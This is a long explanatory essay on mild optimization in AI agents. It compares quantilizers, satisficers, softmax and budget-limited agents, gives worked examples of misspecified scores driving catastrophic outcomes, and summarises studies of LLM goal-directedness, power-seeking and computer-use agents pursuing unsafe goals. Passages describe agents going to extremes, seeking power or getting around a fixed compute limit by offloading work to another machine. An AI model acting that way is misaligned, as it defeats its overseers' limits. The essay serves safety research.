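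This bound depends heavily on its parameters. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues consider much rarer outcomes. In their example of an agent that maintains software, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because the agent probably couldn't achieve any particular one. The theorem also assumes that what the designer values is independent of what the agent can achieve. This is doubtful, since people often base their wishes partly on what is possible.

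Their result in favor of limited optimization, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that maximizes λ times its expected score minus a penalty for departing from a base distribution over policies. When λ, the optimization pressure, is 0, the agent follows the base distribution, and as λ grows, the agent approaches a maximizer. If every policy's expected score is between 0 and 1, no policy can become more than e^λ times as likely as in the base distribution, so a λ of 2.3 gives the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Language model developers often apply this kind of penalty during training to keep a model close to its pretrained version.

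Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer by how it changes a probability distribution over states of the world. When the optimizer's power, k, is zero, the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the average score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the maximum. In one common version, the optimizer multiplies each state's probability by e raised to k times its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

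Their railway example has two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent scores the settings the same way, except that it gives the crash a 1. Suppose the crash has a starting probability of 0.001 and each of the other settings has 0.333.

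| Optimizing power k | Probability of a crash | Agent's average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| 50 | 30.8% | 0.931 | 0.623 |
| 80 | 90.0% | 0.990 | 0.090 |

Some optimization helps people because the agent scores most of the settings correctly. Past a certain point, its one scoring error outweighs everything else, even as the agent's own score keeps improving. A maximizer would always crash the trains, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would crash them 1% of the time and otherwise send both straight, for an average value of 0.891.

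Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's scores must be to rule out such cases. They call a score catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives the average value to people down to its minimum, whatever the optimizer and the starting distribution. With finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, one wrong score is enough. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a test that allowed errors in just 0.1% of them would let a catastrophic score through. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic score has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. (This second result assumes that people assign at least three different values.)

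With continuous states, a test that lets a score disagree with people's values on some small fraction of states is never strict enough, because the score can match those values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst state. Even an agent that cares about everything people care about may weigh those things wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

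Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems prove that harmful scores exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The theorems also describe what happens as optimization becomes unlimited. If a spike contains a billionth of the base distribution's probability, reaching it takes about 30 bits of optimization. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would land on it at most once in 10 million decisions on average, so quantilizers and similar designs can still be fairly safe with a flawed score.

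### Extreme effort for an ordinary result

A ceiling on utility doesn't necessarily keep an agent out of the tail, because it doesn't limit effort. That is why the capped-utility maximizer chose the extreme plan over the careful one. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent will use all the energy it can get if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg.

Suppose the careful plan fails with probability 0.001 and each guard halves the chance of failure. The first guard adds 0.0005 to the expected utility, and the tenth adds only about 0.000001. The gains keep shrinking but never reach 0, so the agent posts every guard it can find. If each guard also lowered utility by 0.0001, the agent would stop at three, but because of that penalty rather than the ceiling on utility.

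A ceiling can help when an agent also cares about something else, which the painting robot does not. If a bonus depends only on the class passing an exam, a good teacher who expects the class to pass has little reason to drill it and can spend the time on better lessons.

Optimization power doesn't always reflect this effort. If 96% of ordinary jobs end with a pink car and we rank outcomes only by whether the car is pink, any success counts as log₂(1/0.96), or 0.06 bits, with or without guards. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a similar example of an AI whose only goal is for a coin not to land heads. It exerts about 1 bit even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, to keep checking that the coin is gone.

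Ranking the plans by expected utility doesn't separate the extreme plan from one that reaches the same probability of success with a better primer. Both are equally far out in the tail, though nobody would worry about the primer. To single out the guards, the scale has to measure something like the energy, money or people a plan uses.

### Small searches with enormous effects

An outcome can also be common on the scale and still matter enormously. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, ensuring that the world is saved takes one bit, and so does ensuring that it is destroyed.

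Knowledge can have the same effect as a lucky find. Another commenter imagined someone of very little intelligence who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account and can now achieve far more than Einstein. Likewise, a painting robot that considered only a few plans could do great damage if one of those plans used a password to the city's power grid.

The quantilizer's guarantee does take the size of the harm into account, but its strength depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one ordinary plan in 50 leads to disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose such a plan up to one time in five. Few human painters have a password to the power grid, so records of their work could make the robot's plans look much safer than they are.

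### Choosing the base distribution

Every measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, assumes a default distribution over outcomes. This can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing, or if it took some default action. Choosing a different default can change whether an agent counts as mild. Posting guards during a paint job counts as about 10 bits of optimization if the default is an ordinary garage where one job in 1,000 involves guards, but only 2 bits if it is a military depot where one job in four does.

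Random movement is a poor base distribution for a robot because almost no sequence of random movements paints a car, so every competent painting robot would look extreme. The score also depends on which options are listed. Adding 9,000 useless plans to the original 1,000 raises the best plan's score from 10.0 to 13.3 bits, although the robot does the same thing.

A designer and a critic therefore have to agree on a base distribution before they measure anything. Human behavior in similar jobs is a natural choice, but there may be none to record for tasks that no human has done.

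### Inability that looks like restraint

An agent can also produce an unremarkable outcome because it tried to produce an extreme one and failed. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where they should have noticed that the goal was unsafe, infeasible or unreliable. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, looked safe because they fully carried out the undesirable behavior in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases. But they showed an intention to pursue the goal anyway in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases, above the 80.8% average for all the models, and mostly lacked the skill to follow through.

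Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate inability from lack of effort by estimating what a model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

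In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair would average 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over a random pair when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that could average at most 16.2 cm, and did, would score 1.

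To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it only to measure a block, recorded its errors, and simulated choosing blocks 10,000 times with errors of that size. The other tasks were to divide blocks on paper into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions, and to do this without being told the heights. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

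Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

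The models' effort did not always match their ability. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so it got a lower score. No model planned and built towers perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on that task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

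Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models fell short because they lost track in longer conversations. They led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task, so long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall. A harder problem is that a model may have goals besides the one in its instructions. For example, developers may have trained it to finish quickly, and it would then stop measuring early for the same reason that the route planner stops searching. Its low score would show that it wasn't doing everything it could to build a tall tower, but it could still be maximizing something else.

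The measure is also too coarse to identify a robot that goes to extremes for a small gain. Suppose three painting robots could each carry out the extreme plan, and random movement never paints a car. The robot that chooses the ordinary plan scores 0.96, the one that chooses the careful plan scores 0.999, and the one that posts guards scores 1. The last two scores differ by about 0.001, which is too little to detect in 30 runs.

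## Judging mildness by how the agent chooses

Two robots can achieve almost the same results with very different programs, so we can also judge an agent by its program. By this structural criterion, an agent is mild if no step of its procedure selects the top-ranked option. For example, a painting robot might take the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. An agent also counts as mild if its limits are not part of its objective, so that no gain in score can justify exceeding them. For example, a robot might take the best plan it can find before a timer stops its search.

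Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators define a maximizer as an agent that gives an objective function to an optimization algorithm and takes the action the algorithm returns. The agent must actually run such an algorithm, so a utility function that someone fits to its behavior afterward does not count.

Looking for a maximizing step in an agent's program is not enough to tell whether the agent is mild, because there is more than one correct way to describe a program. Softmax choice, quantilization and satisficing all appear to avoid picking the top option, but each can be rewritten as maximization.

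### Softmax choice

A softmax agent gives every option some chance and favors the better ones. Let Q(x) be the probability it gives option x before deliberating, and let U(x) be the option's utility. After deliberating, it chooses x with probability

P(x) = Q(x) e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number α sets how strongly the agent favors high utility, much as λ does in Goldilocks' Law.

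Suppose a delivery agent has routes worth 90, 93 and 94 points, considers them equally likely at first, and has an α of 0.5. It then takes them with probabilities of about 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, treat this kind of choice as maximizing

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its starting probabilities, which they interpret as a penalty for the information the decision requires. If all options start equally likely, subtracting this penalty has the same effect as adding a bonus for entropy.

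| Rule | Expected utility | Information cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each route equally often | 92.33 | 0 | 92.33 |
| Softmax | 93.34 | 0.43 | 92.91 |
| Always take the best route | 94 | 2.20 | 91.80 |

Softmax probabilities give the highest net score here. The net score equals a constant minus a measure of how much the agent's probabilities differ from the softmax ones, and that measure is 0 when they match and positive otherwise.

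However, an agent can produce the same probabilities without maximizing anything. Ortega and colleagues describe one that draws options at random from Q and accepts or rejects each without comparing it to the others. In the delivery example, it could accept the 94-point route whenever it drew it, the 93-point route 61% of the time and the 90-point route 14% of the time, and draw again after each rejection. It would then choose routes with exactly the softmax probabilities, after 1.7 draws on average.

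This procedure is useful when there are too many options to examine. Ortega and colleagues give the example of looking for the longest straw in an enormous pile. You have to measure every straw to know which is the longest, but you can tell whether a straw is long enough by measuring it alone.

### Quantilization as a contest with an adversary

The worst-case guarantee that Taylor proved for quantilizers means that a quantilizer with a suitable q solves a maximization problem, which we can write as

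max over p, min over c, of Σ p(x) [U(x) − c(x)]

subject to c(x) ≥ 0 and Σ γ(x) c(x) ≤ k.

Here p(x) is the probability that the agent chooses plan x, and U(x) is the plan's score. The hidden cost c(x) is any harm the score leaves out. In an example from MIRI, an agent told to win money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash, so the crash damage would be part of c. The minimum means an adversary chooses the hidden costs after seeing the agent's probabilities. The adversary can't make any cost negative, and the average cost under the base distribution γ can't exceed k.

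The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the plan whose probability the agent has raised the most compared with γ. The agent therefore maximizes

Σ p(x) U(x) − k × max_x [p(x)/γ(x)].

Suppose four plans are equally common in the base distribution, with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and k is 0.05. Always taking the top plan makes it four times as likely as in the base distribution, so the agent is guaranteed only 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80. Choosing evenly between the top two makes each twice as likely and guarantees 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85. Including the third plan lowers the guarantee to about 0.73, and including all four lowers it to about 0.58. The best choice is therefore a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which chooses evenly between the top two plans.

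If k were only 0.01, always taking the top plan would be best. It would also be best if k stayed at 0.05 but the top plan's score rose from 1 to 1.2, because the guarantee would then be 1.00 for the top plan and 0.95 for the top two. In either case, an agent that really ran this calculation would switch to the top plan. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.5 would still take it only half the time, so the rewriting no longer describes its behavior after either change.

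Conversely, an agent can have an obvious maximizing step and still be about as mild as a quantilizer. Suppose it draws 100 times from 1,000 equally likely plans and takes the best plan it drew. It has only 100 chances to draw any particular plan, so no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit, 1/q. The agent takes the top plan about 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer. Judging mildness therefore depends on which options the agent picks from, and not only on whether it picks the best one.

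### Simon and Stigler on search

Economists had a similar dispute about satisficing. In 1961 George Stigler published a model of search in which a used-car buyer keeps visiting dealers until the expected saving from one more visit is no longer worth the time it takes. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) said that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization."

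Simon did not dispute the mathematics, and had shown the same equivalence for someone selling a house. The seller receives an offer each day from a known distribution and sets the acceptance price that maximizes expected proceeds. In many such problems, the best rule is to accept the first offer above a threshold. An observer who sees a seller accept the first offer above $300,000 therefore can't tell whether the seller calculated that figure or thought it was a good price.

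A rule of this kind can even serve the goal of getting the single best option. In the secretary problem, which Artinger and colleagues discuss, an employer sees candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then hire the first one who is better than all of those. The employer would consider even the second-best candidate a failure, although the rule looks like settling for someone good enough.

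Simon replied by pointing to what the decision maker has to calculate. To find the optimal price, a seller needs to know the distribution of offers on every later day. A seller who lacks this information can start with a high price, watch the offers and gradually adjust the price, without calculating any probabilities. Simon allowed that this might give the same results as optimal search in the long run. But he thought that weighing the marginal costs and returns of search was unrealistic for someone whose problem was already too complex to optimize.

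Used-car dealers provide some evidence for Simon's side. In a 2016 study that Artinger and colleagues describe, nearly all the dealers set a high initial price, kept it for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sold. A standard model of market equilibrium fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but it didn't predict how individual prices changed, and the dealers' rule did. The rule also explained why two nearly identical cars at the same dealership could have different prices, since one had been there longer. So a maximizing model can fit the overall results and still be wrong about how people choose.

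### The cost of deciding how long to think

Treating a satisficer as an optimizer with search costs also leads to a regress, because deciding how long to deliberate takes deliberation too. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent for which maximizing U takes too many resources, so it maximizes U′ = U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating its options. Maximizing U′ is another problem of the same kind, and solving it has a cost that U′ leaves out. Including that cost creates a third problem, and so on, with each problem typically harder than the one before.

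For example, the route planner's first minute of thought brings a net gain of 1 point. If the planner takes 45 seconds to work this out, it loses another 1.5 points, at 2 points per minute. It ends up with 89.5 points and would have done better to drive off immediately, but it couldn't have known that without thinking about it.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the regress for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can choose an amount, or first choose a method for choosing the amount, or a method for choosing that method. Some theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, this series of problems approaches a limit, and they call an action rational if it follows from the best choice at that limit. Thorstad doubts that this describes anything a person with limited time faces, since each level takes more thought and soon adds very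 little.

The regress is a good reply to the claim that every satisficer is really an optimizer once we count all the time and effort it spends. Any agent that finishes deliberating must at some level follow a rule without first working out whether the rule is worth following. But this doesn't make the agent mild, because a rule to search for a thousand years would stop the regress as well as a rule to search for a minute. The regress also doesn't rule out cost-of-computation agents, which can account for the computation used at one level of thinking and use a quick estimate to decide when to stop.

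In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer do the optimizing. They argue that the key issue is what is optimized. A perfectly rational agent optimizes its actions, and an agent with perfect metareasoning also optimizes its computations. Under their alternative, bounded optimality, the designer looks for the program that will do best on a particular machine in a particular environment. The designer does this search once, and the program can then make any number of decisions without repeating it.

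The best program might be a short list of rules with no maximizing step, even though the designer maximized something to find it. By the structural criterion, only the designer is then a maximizer. Similarly, an optimizer that adjusts a neural network during training to raise its score doesn't necessarily produce a network that optimizes anything when it runs.

### Looking at the algorithm that runs

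A defender of the structural criterion can accept all these rewritings and reply that mildness depends on the algorithm the agent actually runs. That algorithm determines what the agent ranks, which options it ranks, and whether a high enough score can override the limit.

In Thorstad's example of a person booking a hotel room, no other advantage can make up for missing a limit. The person wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast, and takes the first one that meets all four conditions. They would reject an excellent $100 room six miles away. An agent that instead subtracted 10 points for each extra mile would accept that room if it was good enough. The drawback of fixed limits is that the person may end up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of the price range.

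Applied to several designs, these questions give the following answers:

| Design | What it ranks | Among which options | Can a higher score overcome the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-utility maximizer | Plans, by expected utility | All the plans it can find | It has no limit on effort |
| Softmax agent | Nothing, if it accepts or rejects options one at a time | Options drawn from Q | Yes, gradually |
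| Quantilizer | Plans, by expected utility | Plans in the base distribution | No, if q is fixed |
| Satisficer that searches | Nothing, since it compares each option with a threshold | Options in the order it finds them | No, but a better option can pass the threshold |
| Cost-of-computation agent | Amounts of thinking, by expected value minus price | Any amount it can pay for | Yes |
| Hard-budget agent | Options, by expected utility | Those it finds within the budget | No, if it can't change the budget |

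The softmax agent shows that even a procedure without a maximizing step can behave almost like a maximizer when the best option is far enough ahead of the rest. If the best route rose in value from 94 to 104 points, the agent would take it 99.5% of the time instead of 57%. It would still accept or reject routes one at a time, but it would reject almost every other route.

A satisficer's mildness depends on its threshold and on the order in which it finds options. With a threshold of 0.95, the painting robot would accept the extreme plan if it found that one first. Raising the threshold to 0.9995 would make it reject the ordinary and careful plans and keep searching until it found the extreme one.

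Like measures of goal-directedness, the structural criterion also depends on how the observer describes the agent. A sorting routine inside a quantilizer finds the top-ranked plan, even if the quantilizer then picks a different one. The test is whether the agent carries out a plan because it ranks highest.

### A price on computation or a fixed limit

An agent with a hard computation budget can look identical from outside to one that weighs the cost of computation. Ortega and colleagues imagine an agent that is trying to maximize U when it unexpectedly runs out of resources and has to settle for the best option it has found so far. To an observer, it seems to have deliberately maximized U − C, where C is the cost of deliberation, even though C was never part of its objective.

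The route planner could be either kind. One version loses 2 points for each minute it thinks and chooses to think for one minute, while another is stopped by a timer after one minute. Both take a route worth 93 points on average. If the delivery becomes ten times as important, the route is worth 900 points with no thinking, 930 with one minute and 940 with two. The first planner would then net 928 points with one minute and 936 with two, so it thinks for two minutes. The second still stops after one.

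If more thinking kept improving the route, a sufficiently important delivery would justify any amount of computing, even with a fixed penalty per unit. The owner may want this when the points correctly measure what is at stake. But when the score is wrong, the penalty fails to stop the agent in exactly the cases where it greatly overestimates the value of continuing.

A fixed limit has a different weakness, because nothing in the agent's objective favors keeping it. If the planner could send its problem to a second computer without a timer, it would expect a better route and have no reason to hold back. A penalty on computation in the objective would still discourage this, as long as it covered computation on other machines. If the designers penalized only the use of the planner's own processor, the planner would have the same reason to use the second computer.

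The limit also has to restrict the right thing. A fast computer might examine every plan for painting a car within a minute, including the one with guards. A limit on computing time would then not rule out that plan, but a ban on hiring guards would. A designer might use both a penalty and a limit, so that the agent has little reason to approach the limit in ordinary cases.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

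Heitzig and his collaborators are trying to design agents that don't maximize an objective. They give the agent an aspiration, such as making the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. This differs from satisficing because overshooting the target is also a failure. For example, a satisficer that has to get at least 3 apples can still get as many as possible, which would violate an aspiration to get exactly 3 on average.

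The method works in steps:

1. For each situation, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. The target has to lie between them.
2. It picks one action expected to bring it to the target or below, and one expected to bring it to the target or above.
3. It chooses between these at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target.
4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target for the next step, at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

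In one example from Heitzig and his collaborators, an agent can walk to a market, which always succeeds, or take public transportation, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. To average 3 apples, it can walk and buy one pack, or take public transportation, which allows an average of anywhere from 2 to 4 apples. Three is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent takes public transportation and arrives in time, it aims halfway between 3 and 6 by tossing a coin to decide between one pack and two. It then averages 4.5 apples when it arrives in time and 3 overall. Heitzig and his collaborators prove that the method always hits the target if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct.

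To find the highest achievable total, the agent has to work out what a maximizer would do. It uses the answer only to set its range, so a program can contain a full maximization and still not act on it. This may still be a risk, because a fault in a later step could make the agent carry out the maximizer's plan it has already worked out.

Hitting an average is also not safe in itself. An agent asked to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could achieve the right average by randomly choosing between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designers therefore want the agent to choose moderate actions. This is usually possible because many policies hit the same target, whereas a maximizing goal typically leaves only one policy or a few equivalent ones.

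Using that freedom well has proved difficult. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. The designers tried two simple measures of how extreme an action is and had the agent minimize each. It harvested the maximum on the first two days with one measure, and with the other it did nothing for four days and then had to rush. They concluded that an agent shouldn't strictly minimize such a measure either, because the measure would then be another objective that might be wrong. They suggest using these measures only to make some actions more likely than others.

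You can still describe the agent as maximizing the closeness of its expected total to the target, but every policy that hits the target does this equally well, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer a more extreme one. Heitzig's group rules out maximizing a function of what happens in the world, but might allow an agent to maximize entropy, which depends on the agent's own probabilities. On this view, a softmax agent's information penalty is acceptable, but its expected utility term is still a problem.

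### Looking inside a trained network

Heitzig's group wants designers to write the decision procedure by hand, so that anyone can check it. Nobody writes the decision procedure of a large language model, so researchers have to look for it in the trained network. The study by Arghal and colleagues shows how much of it researchers can currently find in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

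The model received a text version of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The text showed the whole grid, so the model didn't have to explore or remember anything. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from completely open to mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

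When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. About 99% of its moves were the best available. Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one route. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% without the key. If it ranked routes only by length, the key should have made no difference. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

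They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass along as it works. The best type of probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. It located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, but did worse on walls. The model therefore seems to have a rough map of the grid.

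On average, about 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. These mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of effort.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded just after the model had finished its written reasoning. Its accuracy was only 42% from activations recorded before the reasoning, but there it did better on longer sequences, predicting the first five moves correctly 7% of the time. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row 0.1% of the time. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a path across a grid often repeats the same move. Making the decoder larger didn't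 consistently improve its accuracy, which counts against the idea that it was solving the grid by itself.

So the model's activations contain information about where it is and what it will do next. This is evidence of a plan, but not of a maximizing step. A maximizer that compared every route and took the shortest would have a map and a plan, and so would a satisficer that took the first route it found. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find any routes the model rejected and work out why it rejected them.

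They would also need to show that the model uses the information they decode. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid with a different goal or starting square. This worked only when they changed all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect.

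## Judging mildness by what the agent would do if circumstances changed

Even when researchers can't find a decision procedure inside a network, they can change the network's circumstances and watch what it does, which can distinguish agents that otherwise look alike. The route planner that weighs thinking time against a better route and the one with a timer both think for one minute. They differ only when the delivery becomes more important, because the first planner then thinks for longer. By the counterfactual criterion, an agent is mild if it stays restrained across a range of situations, including ones where going further would be easy.

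To apply the criterion, we vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. The most useful things to vary are the amount of computation search requires, the effects of the agent's actions, its goal, and its opportunities to rewrite itself or build another agent. A critic can't use a utility function copied from the agent's policy to predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

### Cheaper search

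Suppose the painting robot gets a computer that is 100 times as fast. A capped-utility maximizer uses it to look for even safer ways to protect the car. A cost-of-computation agent also searches further, because each step takes less time and so carries a smaller penalty. A satisficer accepts the same plan as before but finds it sooner. A quantilizer with a fixed q still picks from the same top fraction of ordinary plans, although it may judge more accurately which plans belong there. A hard-budget agent examines more plans only if its limit is on time rather than on the number of plans.

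An agent whose results stop improving isn't necessarily mild. The route planner could find nothing better after its second minute, so a free hour of computing wouldn't change its route even if it were a pure maximizer. The test needs a task in which more search would keep improving the results.

### Actions with different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau and colleagues, could mistake the rock for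 an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, will start going left.

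Further experiments can show what the mouse is adapting for. If it stops adjusting to changes in the ice once its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it also stops adjusting to the cheese once its choices no longer affect where it goes, it was adjusting for the sake of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

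Whether a system would adapt to changed circumstances depends on what counts as the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on in cold rooms, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. A designer therefore has to decide whether to test only the finished robot or the training process too. A finished robot might apply only one coat of paint in every test, while retraining it in a garage with frequent thefts would produce a robot that posts guards.

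Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the right decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation, so the proof doesn't cover satisficers or quantilizers. Three mice on the same ice, each following a different rule, show why this matters. The first maximizes its chance of cheese. The second is a satisficer that considers going right first and accepts any direction with at least a 0.4 chance of cheese. The third is a quantilizer with q = 0.5, and its base distribution is the behavior of ordinary mice, which go right 80% of the time.

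| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Maximizer | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.4 | Left | Right | Left 40% of the time |
| 0.2 | Left | Left | Left 40% of the time |

When the chance falls to 0.4, going right still gets the cheese with probability 0.45, so the satisficer doesn't change its behavior. Someone who tried only that change might think the satisficer was no more an agent than the rock. The larger change shows that it does respond to the cheese, but only when its usual choice is no longer good enough. How much circumstances must change before an agent adapts, and how completely it then adapts, tell us more about its mildness than whether it adapts at all.

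Experiments of this kind can work even on agents whose choices are somewhat worse than the best available. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) simulated decision makers such as a doctor who treats patients for diseases that the experimenters can't observe directly. They could work out how the diseases were related by curing one throughout the simulated population and watching how the doctor's treatments changed. Their agents sometimes chose the worse of two actions when the loss was small enough, but the method still identified the causal structure with high accuracy when the researchers allowed fairly large losses.

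MacDermott and colleagues object that the test in *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also worked on, depends on how someone labels the variables. Someone has to tell the algorithm which variables are mechanisms, the rules that determine how other variables behave. In the icy example, the position of the cheese today is an ordinary variable, and how often it is on the right is a mechanism. But the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism. People can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

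For example, suppose a painting robot finds the garage door locked and goes in through a side entrance. We could say that it adapted to a changed world, or that it followed a fixed policy that already covered locked doors. Which description we choose matters a great deal for deciding whether the robot is an agent, but less for judging its mildness, because either way we can see whether it used the side entrance or knocked down a wall.

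MacDermott and colleagues also think changing the environment might improve their own measure, MEG. MEG depends on the situations an agent meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early move that leads them into different situations. They suggest a true goal would keep predicting an agent's behavior after the environment changed, whereas a spurious one would not. If a robot has only painted the car nearest the door, "paint the nearest car" and "paint the car the customer ordered" may predict its behavior equally well. Parking the ordered car at the back would show which goal still predicts what the robot does.

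### A different goal

We could also give the painting robot other goals, such as painting the car blue or mowing a lawn, and see what stays the same. If it posts guards whatever its goal is, the guards are probably a means to many ends. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study this kind of pattern mathematically in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its goal parameter can move its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

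In an example from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to death by a ghost, while going right lets the player reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer takes the outcome worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
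|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The maximizer favors survival under four of the six goals and death under two. The satisficer favors survival under two and is equally likely to live or die under the other four.

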